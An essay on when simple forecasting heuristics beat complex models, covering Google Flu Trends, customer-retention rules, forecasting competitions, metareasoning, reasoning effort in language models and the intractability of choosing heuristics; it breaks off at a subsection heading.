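Every Friday, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of the previous week's doctor visits that were related to flu. Google Flu Trends estimated the share for the current week from people's web searches. Its engineers picked 45 variables, combined them in a weighted sum and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But correlation is a poor measure of accuracy because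 it ignores constant errors. For example, predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each is 10 too low.

Google Flu Trends was trained on data in which flu peaked in winter, and it missed the swine flu that spread in the summer of 2009. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated doctor visits for flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google revised the model twice more and shut it down in 2015.

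Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's predictions with a "recency heuristic", which predicts that this week's share will equal the latest published one. If *o*ₜ is the official figure for week *t* and *p*ₜ is the prediction, the rule is

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁

The heuristic has no parameters to estimate. Over all the weeks for which Google's predictions exist, from March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. For scale, flu accounted for 1% to 8% of visits and averaged 1.8%, according to *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Gigerenzer article reposted by The Living Library. The heuristic also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the CDC's ten regions.

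The researchers suggest three reasons. Google's model had learned a seasonal pattern that the swine flu broke. Its first two versions became less accurate over time, while the heuristic's error stayed fairly constant. Healthy people may also search for flu terms because they have seen the news.

These explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that the two methods differed in their data as well as their complexity. The heuristic used last week's figure for flu visits, and Google's model did not. Because the heuristic predicts no change, its mean error equals the average change from one week to the next. Flu visits therefore changed by an average of only 0.20 percentage points a week, so last week's figure was already a close estimate of this week's.

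The study also tested a linear regression with two parameters, which, like the heuristic, used only last week's figure. The researchers re-estimated it every week. It was as accurate as the heuristic overall, although the heuristic had the smaller error in most weeks in eight of the ten regions. So being simpler than the regression did not make the heuristic less accurate overall, but most of its lead over Google came from better data. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues had already found that regressions on past CDC reports beat Google's model. They also found that combining the reports with Google's estimates worked better than using either alone, so the search data added some information.

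The CDC revises its figures after publishing them, and the main analysis used the final versions, which nobody had at the time. In a footnote, Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeat the analysis with the first published figures, leaving out some weeks between May and October when those figures are missing.

| Measure, using first-published figures | Recency heuristic | Regression | Google Flu Trends |
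|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (percentage points) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 13% | 12% | 20% |
| Median ratio of error to the heuristic's error | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.62 |

Here the regression did better than the heuristic on both averages. The last row, which compares the methods week by week, shows that the heuristic was closer in more than half of the weeks. The regression must therefore have done better on average by making smaller errors in the weeks when the heuristic was badly wrong. Which method is preferable depends on whether a health service cares more about accuracy in ordinary weeks or about avoiding large misses.

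Timing also complicates the comparison. The heuristic can't make its prediction for a week until that Friday, when the CDC reports on the week before, whereas Google updated its estimate daily. An official who wanted a number on Tuesday would have had to use a CDC figure from two weeks earlier, and the study did not test how well that works.

The researchers also proposed their rule after Google's failure was public knowledge. The rule had no parameters to tune to the data, but they could still choose which rule to propose. They also tried using the figure from the same week of the previous year as the prediction. That rule is equally simple, but its error was 0.73 percentage points, nearly twice Google's, so a forecaster who wants to rely on a single number has to know which one to use.

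### Is simplicity the reason?

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published four commentaries on the flu study. In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle (2021) agrees that the heuristic clearly beat Google's model, but attributes this to the heuristic's ability to adapt after a shift, as in the example of weekly sales that rise from 100 to 200. Some very simple models, such as one that always predicts the long-run average, cannot adapt at all.

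This adaptability has a price, because the latest value includes random noise. Suppose that weekly sales vary around a steady level with a noise variance of *σ*². Someone who knows the level and always predicts it has an expected squared error of *σ*². Someone who repeats last week's sales has an error of 2*σ*², since last week's noise is added to this week's. Now let the level shift by an amount *d* without either of them noticing. From the second week after the shift, the errors are

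- *σ*² + *d*² for predicting the old level
- 2*σ*² for repeating the latest value

Repeating the latest value, the "naive" rule, is better only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 10 units, the naive rule has an average squared error of 200 with or without a shift. The alternative has an error of 1,000 after a shift of 30 units and 100 without a shift. A forecaster who expects occasional large shifts may accept the naive rule's higher error in quiet periods.

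Castle adds that forecasters can build the same adaptability into models that use big data. The recency heuristic also fails when a quantity keeps growing. In an epidemic that doubles every week, it predicts half the true figure. It may not be the best rule for flu either. Castle cites Doornik's findings that the season and the calendar matter greatly, that unusually high flu levels at Thanksgiving point to a bad winter, and that searches for "cough" and "high fever" help predict doctor visits.

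Castle argues that a strict statistical filter solves overfitting. If a forecaster tests 10,000 irrelevant variables, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, one will pass on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that Google had reduced 50 million search terms to 45 and its model failed anyway. With 50 million terms, Castle's example threshold would let through about 5,000 irrelevant ones, so the filter would have to be far stricter. Even then, it would protect only against accidental correlations, because a real link between searches and illness can disappear when people change how they search.

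Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the flu study covers a single time series, which makes general conclusions hard to draw. They also note that the heuristic gives a single number without a range, but a hospital deciding how many beds to keep free needs to know how likely a much worse week is.

Ben Taieb and Taylor suggest training one "global" model on many series. One region's flu history contains few outbreaks, but a model trained on fifty regions can learn how outbreaks usually rise and fall, and can be more complex with less risk of overfitting. The extra data changes the trade-off between bias and variance that makes simple rules attractive. They add that the classical trade-off does not explain why some very large neural networks fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well.

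Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that global models are an excellent direction for testing, although they doubt that any method can anticipate an unexpected shock. They also report a new test of their own, using a formula that Green had proposed:

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(*o*ₜ₋₁ − *o*ₜ₋₂)

The number *a* sets how much of the latest weekly change the forecaster expects to continue. Setting *a* = 0 gives the recency heuristic, and *a* = 1 gives a "trend-recency" heuristic, which predicts that the share will change by as much as it did last week. For example, if visits rose from 2% to 3%, the forecast is 3% with *a* = 0, 3.5% with *a* = 0.5, and 4% with *a* = 1.

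The best value of *a* on data from 2004 to 2007 was 0.44. On the original test period, the plain recency heuristic had a mean absolute error of 0.198, compared with 0.183 when *a* was 0.20 and 0.176 when *a* was 0.70. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call the improvement slight, and the plain heuristic's mean percentage error was within 1% of the estimated model's. But every value of *a* between 0 and 1 had a mean absolute error no larger than ignoring the trend did, and the best value reduced the error by 13%, so it was worth using one more past number.

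### Which customers will come back?

A shop whose customers don't sign contracts cannot tell when one has left for good. Since the 1910s, marketers have treated customers as active only if they have bought something in the last *t* months, a rule researchers now call the hiatus heuristic. Catalogue companies, for example, removed people from their mailing lists after a year without a purchase.

In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim tested this rule against the Pareto/NBD model, which assumes that each customer buys at random moments, at a personal rate, until he or she stops for good at some unknown time. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm told them that they used a limit of nine months. The researchers estimated the model on the first half of the data and compared its predictions with what customers did later. As Katsikopoulos and colleagues report, the heuristic misclassified 23% of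 the airline's customers and the model 27%. For the clothing firm, the figures were 17% and 25%, and for an online CD retailer the two methods tied. (The Behavioral Economics Guide (2016) gives the model an error of 26% for the airline.)

Part of the explanation may be that individual customers' behaviour is too random for anyone to predict well, so a better model can improve the forecasts only a little. Huang (2012), in *To model, or not to model*, simulated customers whose behaviour followed a known probabilistic model. Even a forecaster who knew that model exactly usually could not identify the best future customers accurately, and a simple heuristic could do as well.

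The Pareto/NBD model is also a weak stand-in for machine learning. Its standard version uses only the time of the last purchase, the number of purchases and the length of the observation period. *Comparative models in customer base analysis* (Xie, 2020) compared a more flexible variant with machine learning on data from a mobile game, a CD retailer and an online grocer. Machine learning was better overall at predicting which customers would become inactive, while the Pareto/NBD variant was better at predicting how often they would buy. The paper did not test the hiatus heuristic, so its results don't show whether machine learning would have beaten it.

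Florian Artinger and colleagues directly compared a simple heuristic with machine learning at the American Marketing Association's 2018 Winter Academic Conference. They collected 60 datasets on events that may or may not recur, 24 from retail and the rest on subjects such as hospital admissions, droughts, terrorist attacks and sports titles. Each method learned from the first half of the time periods and predicted which events would recur in the second half. The heuristic predicted a recurrence if the event had happened in the later half of the learning period.

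The heuristic had the highest average accuracy, ahead of random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), logistic regression and two probabilistic purchase models. But it was the best method on only 60% of the datasets. For example, it predicted the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest poorly, because the time since a country's last win matters little.

The scoring may have favoured the heuristic. Artinger and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for events that recur and events that do not. But they counted a statistical model as predicting a recurrence only if it gave a probability above 50%. Suppose 10 out of 100 customers will return, and a model correctly identifies a group of likely buyers but gives each a 40% chance of returning. With a 50% cutoff, it predicts that nobody will return. It is right about all 90 who stay away and wrong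 about all 10 who return, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for coin flips.

One of the competing models, a logistic regression that uses only the time since the last event, gives a probability that falls steadily as that time grows. With a fixed cutoff, it is a hiatus rule with a different time limit. Yet Artinger and colleagues report that all the complex methods did worse than the heuristic. Since both rules use the same single fact, the difference in performance must come from their time limits, not from the heuristic ignoring information. Artinger and colleagues write that the results stay qualitatively the same with the best cutoffs, but they give no figures.

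Recency was the most useful variable in 42 of the study's 60 datasets. The heuristic's lead was larger where the other variables added little, and the number of cases had no detectable effect on that lead. This suggests that the heuristic does well more because one dominant cue makes the others redundant than because data are scarce.

Simple heuristics and machine learning also had similar error rates in ordinary classification. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) describes 64 tasks in which fast-and-frugal trees and tallying each made errors in 20.9% of cases, against 20.4% for CART, a standard decision-tree method. CART did better on the easier tasks and the simple rules did better on the harder ones. Since CART dates from 1984 and was designed to produce readable trees, these results are little guide to how simple rules compare with stronger methods.

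### Ninety-seven comparisons

Advocates of heuristics often cite *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015), a review of 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was better than the complex one or about as good. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

The review counts a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it uses. An average of several forecasts is therefore simple, though Brighton and Gigerenzer disagree. In one of the review's best examples, the simple method used more information than the models it outperformed. Graefe took nine regression models that forecast US presidential elections and gave their variables equal weights, which reduced the error by 5%. Putting all 27 variables from the nine models into a single equal-weights model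 helped much more. The combined model's error was 48% below that of the typical original model and 29% below that of the best one.

Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude and do not claim to have found every relevant study. They looked especially hard for cases where complexity helped and wrote to other researchers to ask for more. But they rated the methods' simplicity themselves, and one research team rejected their reading of its results on neural networks.

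Many of Green and Armstrong's figures also compare simple methods with the average complex method. A forecaster would rather know how the best complex method did, if it could have been identified in advance. This matters for the M competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ask entrants to forecast data that the organisers have held back. In the first, published in 1982, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error on average than the more complex ones. That advantage fell to 27% in the second competition and to less than 1% in the third, published in 2000. Green and Armstrong suggest that entrants had learned from the earlier results and submitted fewer bad complex methods. If so, the large early gaps reflected how badly some complex methods had been built, and are weak evidence about complexity itself.

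### The election rule

The flu study cites another success for simple rules, the "13 keys to the White House". The historian Allan Lichtman derived the keys from US elections between 1860 and 1980 and fixed them before the 1984 election. Each key is a true-or-false statement, for example that the economy is not in recession during the campaign. The method is a form of tallying, and it predicts that the party in the White House will lose if six or more keys are false.

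Katsikopoulos and his co-authors wrote that the rule had predicted every election since 1984, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when polls and statistical models favoured Hillary Clinton. Katsikopoulos and Canellas acknowledge a difficulty with 2016, because Lichtman says the keys predict who wins the most votes, and Trump did not. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* challenges Lichtman's account of what he had forecast. In 2000, Lichtman predicted that Al Gore would win, and Gore won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Before 2024, the rule had therefore missed one election whether it is judged on the popular vote (2016) or the presidency (2000), and its record looks perfect only if the standard changes between those two elections.

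In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency. "I own up to it," Lichtman said in The National's *Election predictor Allan Lichtman explains wrong prediction amid Donald Trump's seismic victory* (2024). According to Scripps News, he later said in a live video on his YouTube channel that he did not think the keys were the problem, and he pointed to the Democrats' public attacks on Joe Biden. In FOX 5 DC's *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024* (2024), he blamed misinformation and said that the keys depend on a rational, pragmatic electorate. A rule that depends on voters behaving as they used to can fail when their behavior changes, as Google Flu Trends did after a similar kind of change.

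The record since 1984 is now nine out of eleven by either standard. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so the keys probably have some value, although several of those elections were easy to call. It is harder to judge how much credit the rule itself deserves, because somebody has to decide whether a candidate is charismatic or a policy change is major. In 2016 exactly six keys were false, so judging one of them true would have reversed the forecast. The statistical forecast that Katsikopoulos and Canellas contrast with the keys gave Trump a 28.6% chance in that election. Events with that probability should happen more than a quarter of the time, so his win does not discredit the forecast.

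### Newer competitions and pretrained models

Most of the evidence for simple rules predates the methods that forecasters now use. A complex method won the fourth M competition, M4, in which entrants forecast 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl's winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives recent values the most weight. Ben Taieb and Taylor point out that top entries used global models, which are fitted to many series at once. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite M4 as another case in which simple models did better than complex ones, but Castle uses it as a counterexample to the claim that simplicity brings accuracy.

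Machine learning did poorly on its own in M4, however. In *The M4 Competition* (2020), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report that none of the six pure machine learning entries beat an average of three smoothing methods. Only one beat a seasonally adjusted version of the rule that repeats the latest value. The winner combined a simple method with a neural network that learned what the method missed, much as Jones and Love's regression starts from a heuristic and adjusts it using the data.

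The evidence for machine learning was stronger in M5, where entrants forecast sales of products at Walmart stores. The winner used LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each one corrects errors in the earlier ones. *M5 accuracy competition* (2022), by the same three authors, reports that the winner beat the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, by more than 20%. Fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark, so a firm without expert forecasters might still have done best with the simple method. But the winner's result casts doubt on the view that heuristics are the better choice in business, which the flu study lists as a changeable field.

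In the M6 competition, teams had to estimate how each of 100 shares and funds would rank against the others over the coming month. Most did worse than a benchmark that gave every rank the same probability. Traders in financial markets quickly exploit any pattern they find, which tends to remove it, whereas the thousands of products in M5 shared weekly patterns and holiday peaks that a global model could learn.

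Heuristics used to be a natural choice for small datasets. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets to make predictions from tables it has never seen. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN classified cases more accurately in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. It gets its prior from the artificial datasets, so it is close in spirit to the models with priors of intermediate strength that beat both tallying and ordinary regression. The test did not include tallying or take-the-best, and it split the data randomly, so it does not show how well TabPFN predicts when conditions change over time.

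Developers have also pretrained models on large collections of time series. One of these, Amazon's Chronos-2, can forecast a new series without further training, and on public benchmarks its average error is much smaller than that of a rule that repeats the value from the same point in the last season. Such benchmarks use past data, so a model's training data may include other series from the test period. Those series could reflect the effects of a shock, such as a pandemic, that no forecaster could have known about at the time, which would make the test easier than the out-of-population test it was meant to be.

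### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Questions about future events avoid that risk because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Forecasting contests ask about elections, wars and new products, which are close to what Gigerenzer means by uncertainty. His stable-world principle implies that complex models should have no advantage on these questions.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was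 similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the principle, in which complex models work only in stable worlds. They are still compatible with the claim that a heuristic can do well under uncertainty, because the contests compare machines with people, and a simple rule such as "expect no change" might also score well on many of the questions. An AI system can use that rule too and, unlike the recency heuristic, can drop it when news suggests a change.

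Gigerenzer's group also makes a narrower claim. In *Fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2025) outline when such rules perform well and when they do not. Forecasting flu visits one week ahead meets the conditions for the recency heuristic, because visits change slowly and the CDC publishes the latest figure. For a new problem, a forecaster can check whether a simple rule performs well, with little extra work, by running it alongside the complex model on later data. Castle, Ben Taieb and Taylor all support this kind of testing, which would have exposed the faults of Google Flu Trends years before Google closed it.

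## When is it rational for a machine to stop computing?

A simple rule that predicts slightly worse than a complex model can still be the better choice if it saves enough computation, because computing takes time and energy that the machine or its owner could use for something else. This argument for heuristics would hold even if the data had no noise, the world didn't change, and more computation always improved accuracy.

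### The value of one more computation

Suppose a machine must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 10. Action B is worth 14 with probability 0.25 and 6 otherwise, which makes 8 on average. Without further thought, the machine should choose A. If it first works out what B is really worth, it will find 14 a quarter of the time, switch to B and gain 4. The rest of the time it will stay with A and gain nothing. Finding out is therefore worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the machine should do it only if the computation costs less than 1. In general,

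net value of a computation = expected value of the best action afterwards − value of the best action now − cost of the computation

A computation that cannot change the decision has no value. If A were worth 15, for example, the machine would have no reason to study B. Errors in the computation also lower its value. Suppose it only classifies B as good or bad, and is right 80% of the time. A "good" result then raises B's average value to about 10.6, just above A, and the computation is worth 0.2 instead of 1. If it is right only 70% of the time, a "good" result raises B's average value to only 9.5. The machine would choose A whatever the result, so it shouldn't run the computation, however little time it takes.

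But two of these 70% computations can be useful together. If they are independent and both favour B, B's average value is about 11.2, and having both results is worth 0.22. A machine that looked only one step ahead would never run the first one. The expected gain from a computation therefore has to include the gain from later computations that it makes worthwhile, which makes the rule much harder to apply.

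*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites or stay idle for a value of 1. The first site has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. The second has silver, worth 3, and the third has copper, worth 2, each with probability 1/2. The robot has 5 units of time for tests. The silver test takes 3 units, and the other two take 2 each. Without any tests, the best choice is to dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. The best plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds silver, it should test for gold next, because finding copper could no longer change its choice. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, but finding it requires a search through possible plans, and their number grows quickly with the number of sites.

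### From good computations to good programs

Working out which computations are worthwhile is itself a computation, and it also takes time. Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning about reasoning metareasoning. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that perfect metareasoning is seldom useful because choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. They compared four standards that a designer could set for a machine:

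- Perfect rationality: the machine always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No machine can do this outside trivial settings, because choosing takes time.
- Calculative rationality: the machine eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the machine finds the best combination of computations and action.
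- Bounded optimality: the machine runs the program that performs best on its hardware in its environment.

The fourth standard applies to the whole program instead of to single decisions. If *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the average performance of program *l* on machine *M* in environment *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = the program *l* that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), among all programs that *M* can run

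One of their examples shows why the most accurate procedure may not belong in that program. A machine has three procedures, which produce answers of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7 seconds. If the deadline is always 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest procedure. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and having no answer scores 0, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and scores 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure scores 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure first and then the 5-second one also scores 0.25, and it is more likely to produce an answer.

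Russell and Subramanian also show how to design a program without knowing when the deadline will fall. The program runs the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. In the example, this sequence beats the program designed for the random deadline if it runs on a machine four times as fast. They prove a general version of the result, in which faster hardware again makes up for not knowing the deadline. But they constructed strictly bounded-optimal programs only for very simple machines, and expected the strict standard to be hard to reach with more complex ones.

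Practical systems use approximations. *Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) develops a way to do part of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how one more computation would affect its choice. Chess programs have long used even simpler policies that limit how far ahead they search. These approximations work, but they are not guaranteed to be the best available.

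### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. They define the best heuristic for a situation as

*h*\* = the heuristic *h* that maximises E[utility of the result] − E[cost of running *h*]

where E stands for the expected value and the choice is limited to heuristics that the brain in question can carry out. The cost includes whatever the person could have done with the same time and attention.

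Suppose a machine sorts parcels. Each check of a parcel takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time, while the majority verdict of three independent checks is right 78% of the time. If moving a parcel takes 1 second, the machine correctly sorts 0.35 parcels per second with single checks and only 0.20 with triple checks. If moving a parcel takes 20 seconds, triple checks are slightly better, at 0.034 parcels per second compared with 0.033 for single checks. The extra checks are therefore worth the time only when moving a parcel takes much longer than checking it.

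The same reasoning can explain some heuristics that psychologists first identified by observation. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable standard is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly. They also cite research on quick visual judgements, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In a standard model, people add up the evidence for each answer and stop when the difference reaches a threshold. Bogacz and colleagues calculated the threshold that earns the most reward per second. People gather more evidence than that threshold requires, although psychologists often conclude that people think too little.

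Resource rationality gives designers less reason to copy people than one might expect. The formula depends on what a brain can do and how valuable its time is. A computer differs in both, so the best heuristic for it will often be different. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the idea mainly as a method for building models of the mind. A designer can use the same method with the machine's abilities and the value of its time in the formula, and can still include human heuristics among the candidates.

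### Would human limits make a machine cleverer?

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human intelligence to the three limits that Fabi and Hagendorff later started from. People learn from few examples because their time is short, and they break problems into parts and reuse old solutions because each brain has a fixed capacity. Language, teaching and institutions make up for people's inability to copy knowledge from one brain to another.

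The Rubik's cube shows the effect of limited computation. Researchers proved that 20 moves are enough to solve any scrambled cube, but the shortest solutions fill a huge table and have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. A machine with enough memory can use the table and doesn't need such goals.

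Griffiths concludes that designers may want human-like properties in machines that face human-like constraints. Few machines face them, because an engineer can usually collect more data, buy more computing power or copy what one machine has learned to another. This often works better than designing good assumptions. Griffiths gives a space probe as an exception, since it has little power, a slow connection to Earth and nobody nearby to help it. A program that adapts to individual users also faces a human-like constraint, because people may abandon it if it learns too slowly.

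But, as Fabi and Hagendorff acknowledge, limiting an algorithm's resources will not alone make it learn efficiently. Cutting a chess program's search time by 90% makes it play worse and does not give it a grandmaster's judgement. Limits make efficient methods more valuable, but something still has to find them. For people, evolution found some of them over a very long time.

Machine learning has a counterpart to this process, which Griffiths calls a possible way to study human assumptions. In metalearning, a program learns how to learn. One popular method looks for a starting point *θ* that minimises

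the sum over tasks *t* of *L*ₜ(*θ* − *α*∇*L*ₜ(*θ*))

Here *L*ₜ is the error on task *t*, the expression in brackets is the network after one small learning step on that task, and *α* sets the size of the step. An inner loop learns each task from limited data, as a person does in a lifetime. An outer loop adjusts the starting point until this brief learning works well across many tasks, as evolution might. The limit on the inner loop is useful only because the outer loop searches for assumptions that suit it, and that search can use a lot of data and computation.

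These are all limits on resources. Random noise in a machine's decisions and restrictions that designers impose for safety are different kinds of limits, and the need to save computation does not justify either of them.

### Reasoning effort in language models

The question of when to stop is now commercially important. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Every extra token costs money and makes the user wait.

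More reasoning can also make answers worse. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, cite work by Chen and colleagues on "overthinking", in which reasoning models spend extra tokens that don't improve their answers or that make them worse. To see one way this could happen, suppose that each time a model reviews its answer, it corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.20 and spoils a right one with probability 0.05. If its first answers are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones, one review lowers accuracy to 87.5% on the easy questions and raises it to 57.5% on the hard ones. With repeated reviews, accuracy on both approaches 80%. The model therefore needs some way to tell easy questions from hard ones.

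In 2016 Graves described a neural network that learns when to stop computing. Yin and Feng list three methods from 2026 for choosing how a model works on a task. Ares chooses a level of effort for each step, and its developers report up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. BoundaryRouter decides whether a model can answer directly or must work as an agent, taking several steps and using tools. Select-then-Solve picks a style of reasoning for each task, and its developers found that no single style was best for all tasks.

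Yin and Feng propose E3 ("estimate, execute, expand"), an approach for coding agents. The agent estimates how many files a task involves, tries the smallest change that might work, and looks at more of the code only if a check fails. They tested this in July 2026 on 121 simulated editing tasks. About a third involved one file, a third several, and a third had a hidden dependency that a plain text search would miss. The simulation used no language model. Every policy could make any edit once it had seen the relevant code, so the policies differed only in what they looked at. Yin and Feng measured resource use as a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full.

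| Policy | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Files read in full | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 4,421 | 8.5 | 122.9 |
| Fixed search and edit | 67% | 404 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Adaptive retrieval | 100% | 410 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| E3 | 100% | 403 | 0.7 | 18.6 |

The lowest possible cost of a solution averaged 11.7. E3's cost was 16% lower than that of adaptive retrieval, which reads the files that a search finds and follows their connections to other files. This comparison is fairer than the one Yin and Feng emphasise, in which E3 costs 85% less than reading everything first, a policy they designed as a worst case. Compared with adaptive retrieval, E3's cost was about 45% lower on the simplest tasks but higher on those with a hidden dependency, where it often started small and had to try again.

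The "expand" step made the low estimates safe. Without it, the agent failed all 18 tasks whose wording didn't show how much work they involved, and its success rate fell to 85%. When the researchers reworded the instructions so that the estimator's keywords no longer worked, the estimator underestimated 33% of the tasks instead of 15%. E3 still solved every task, and its average cost rose by only 9%, but this success depended on a check that always caught incomplete edits. Where the tests are poor, an agent that starts small may stop too early without detecting its mistake.

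The researchers also gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, five editing tasks in a real software library of ten files. They ran each task three times under each of three sets of instructions. Even when told to read everything first, the model opened only one to four files. With the E3 instructions, it used 18% fewer tokens than with the thorough ones and 4% fewer than with a standard agent loop, but the savings varied by task. The two simplest edits showed no clear difference. On one renaming task, the model used 76,000 tokens with E3 and 116,000 with the standard loop, while on another it used the most tokens with E3.

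With the thorough instructions, the model failed all three runs of the hardest task, once because it hit the provider's usage limit. The standard loop completed all 15 of its runs, while E3 completed 14 and hit the same limit on the other. There were too few runs to tell whether the extra reading caused the failures. The results suggest that GPT-4o already recognised simple edits fairly well, but they provide little evidence about newer models that produce long chains of reasoning.

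### Is choosing the right heuristic too hard?

E3 uses a simple rule to decide how much effort a task needs, but someone had to find that rule first. Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox of heuristics, each suited to particular situations. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) explains why this is appealing as an account of rationality. People ought to use simple heuristics when these are highly accurate and take little effort, and people are able to use them. It is less clear that anyone can assemble the right toolbox.

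In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) turned this doubt into a mathematical problem. They start with a set of situations, a set of actions and a score between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation. The task is to find a toolbox that runs fast, ignores most of the available information and reaches some minimum average score.

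Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. A method is "fast" if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether you can choose from a list of possible three-person teams so that everybody is on exactly one team. They show how to translate any such puzzle quickly into a toolbox problem, so a fast way to find good toolboxes would also solve the team puzzle quickly.

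Satisficing does not avoid this difficulty, because the proof also covers toolboxes that only have to be good enough. The researchers prove the same result for resource-rational minds, so taking into account the computation that thinking uses does not make the problem easier. Gigerenzer and two colleagues had already objected that every added constraint makes optimisation more demanding. A classically rational mind, by contrast, is easy to specify, because a short program can check every action and pick the best, but that program takes too long to run. Heuristics make the decision itself easy, but selecting the right heuristics is hard.

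Conitzer and Sandholm found similar difficulties in choosing computations. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second. With six, it should spend all of them on the third, where the savings come late but are larger. The company therefore cannot build the best plan by adding one hour at a time. Dividing the time is NP-hard even if the company knows exactly how much each hour will save. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the one before.

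#### What the proofs assume

These results show that no fast method solves every case if P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check fast. Whether they differ was still an open question in early December 2026, according to *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026). Conitzer and Sandholm also studied a more general problem, in which a machine chooses among tests to find out what state the world is in. This problem is PSPACE-hard, so P differing from NP would be more than enough to rule out a fast method for it.

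None of these proofs uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A computer program checked the refutation, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The result does affect how people should interpret the earlier proofs. Rich and colleagues describe intractable problems as needing astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs, which doesn't follow from P differing from NP. For example, a method that takes 2^√*n* steps does not count as fast, but for *n* = 100 it needs only 1,024 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The Exponential Time Hypothesis supported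 the more pessimistic reading until it was refuted.

#### Learned and evolved selection

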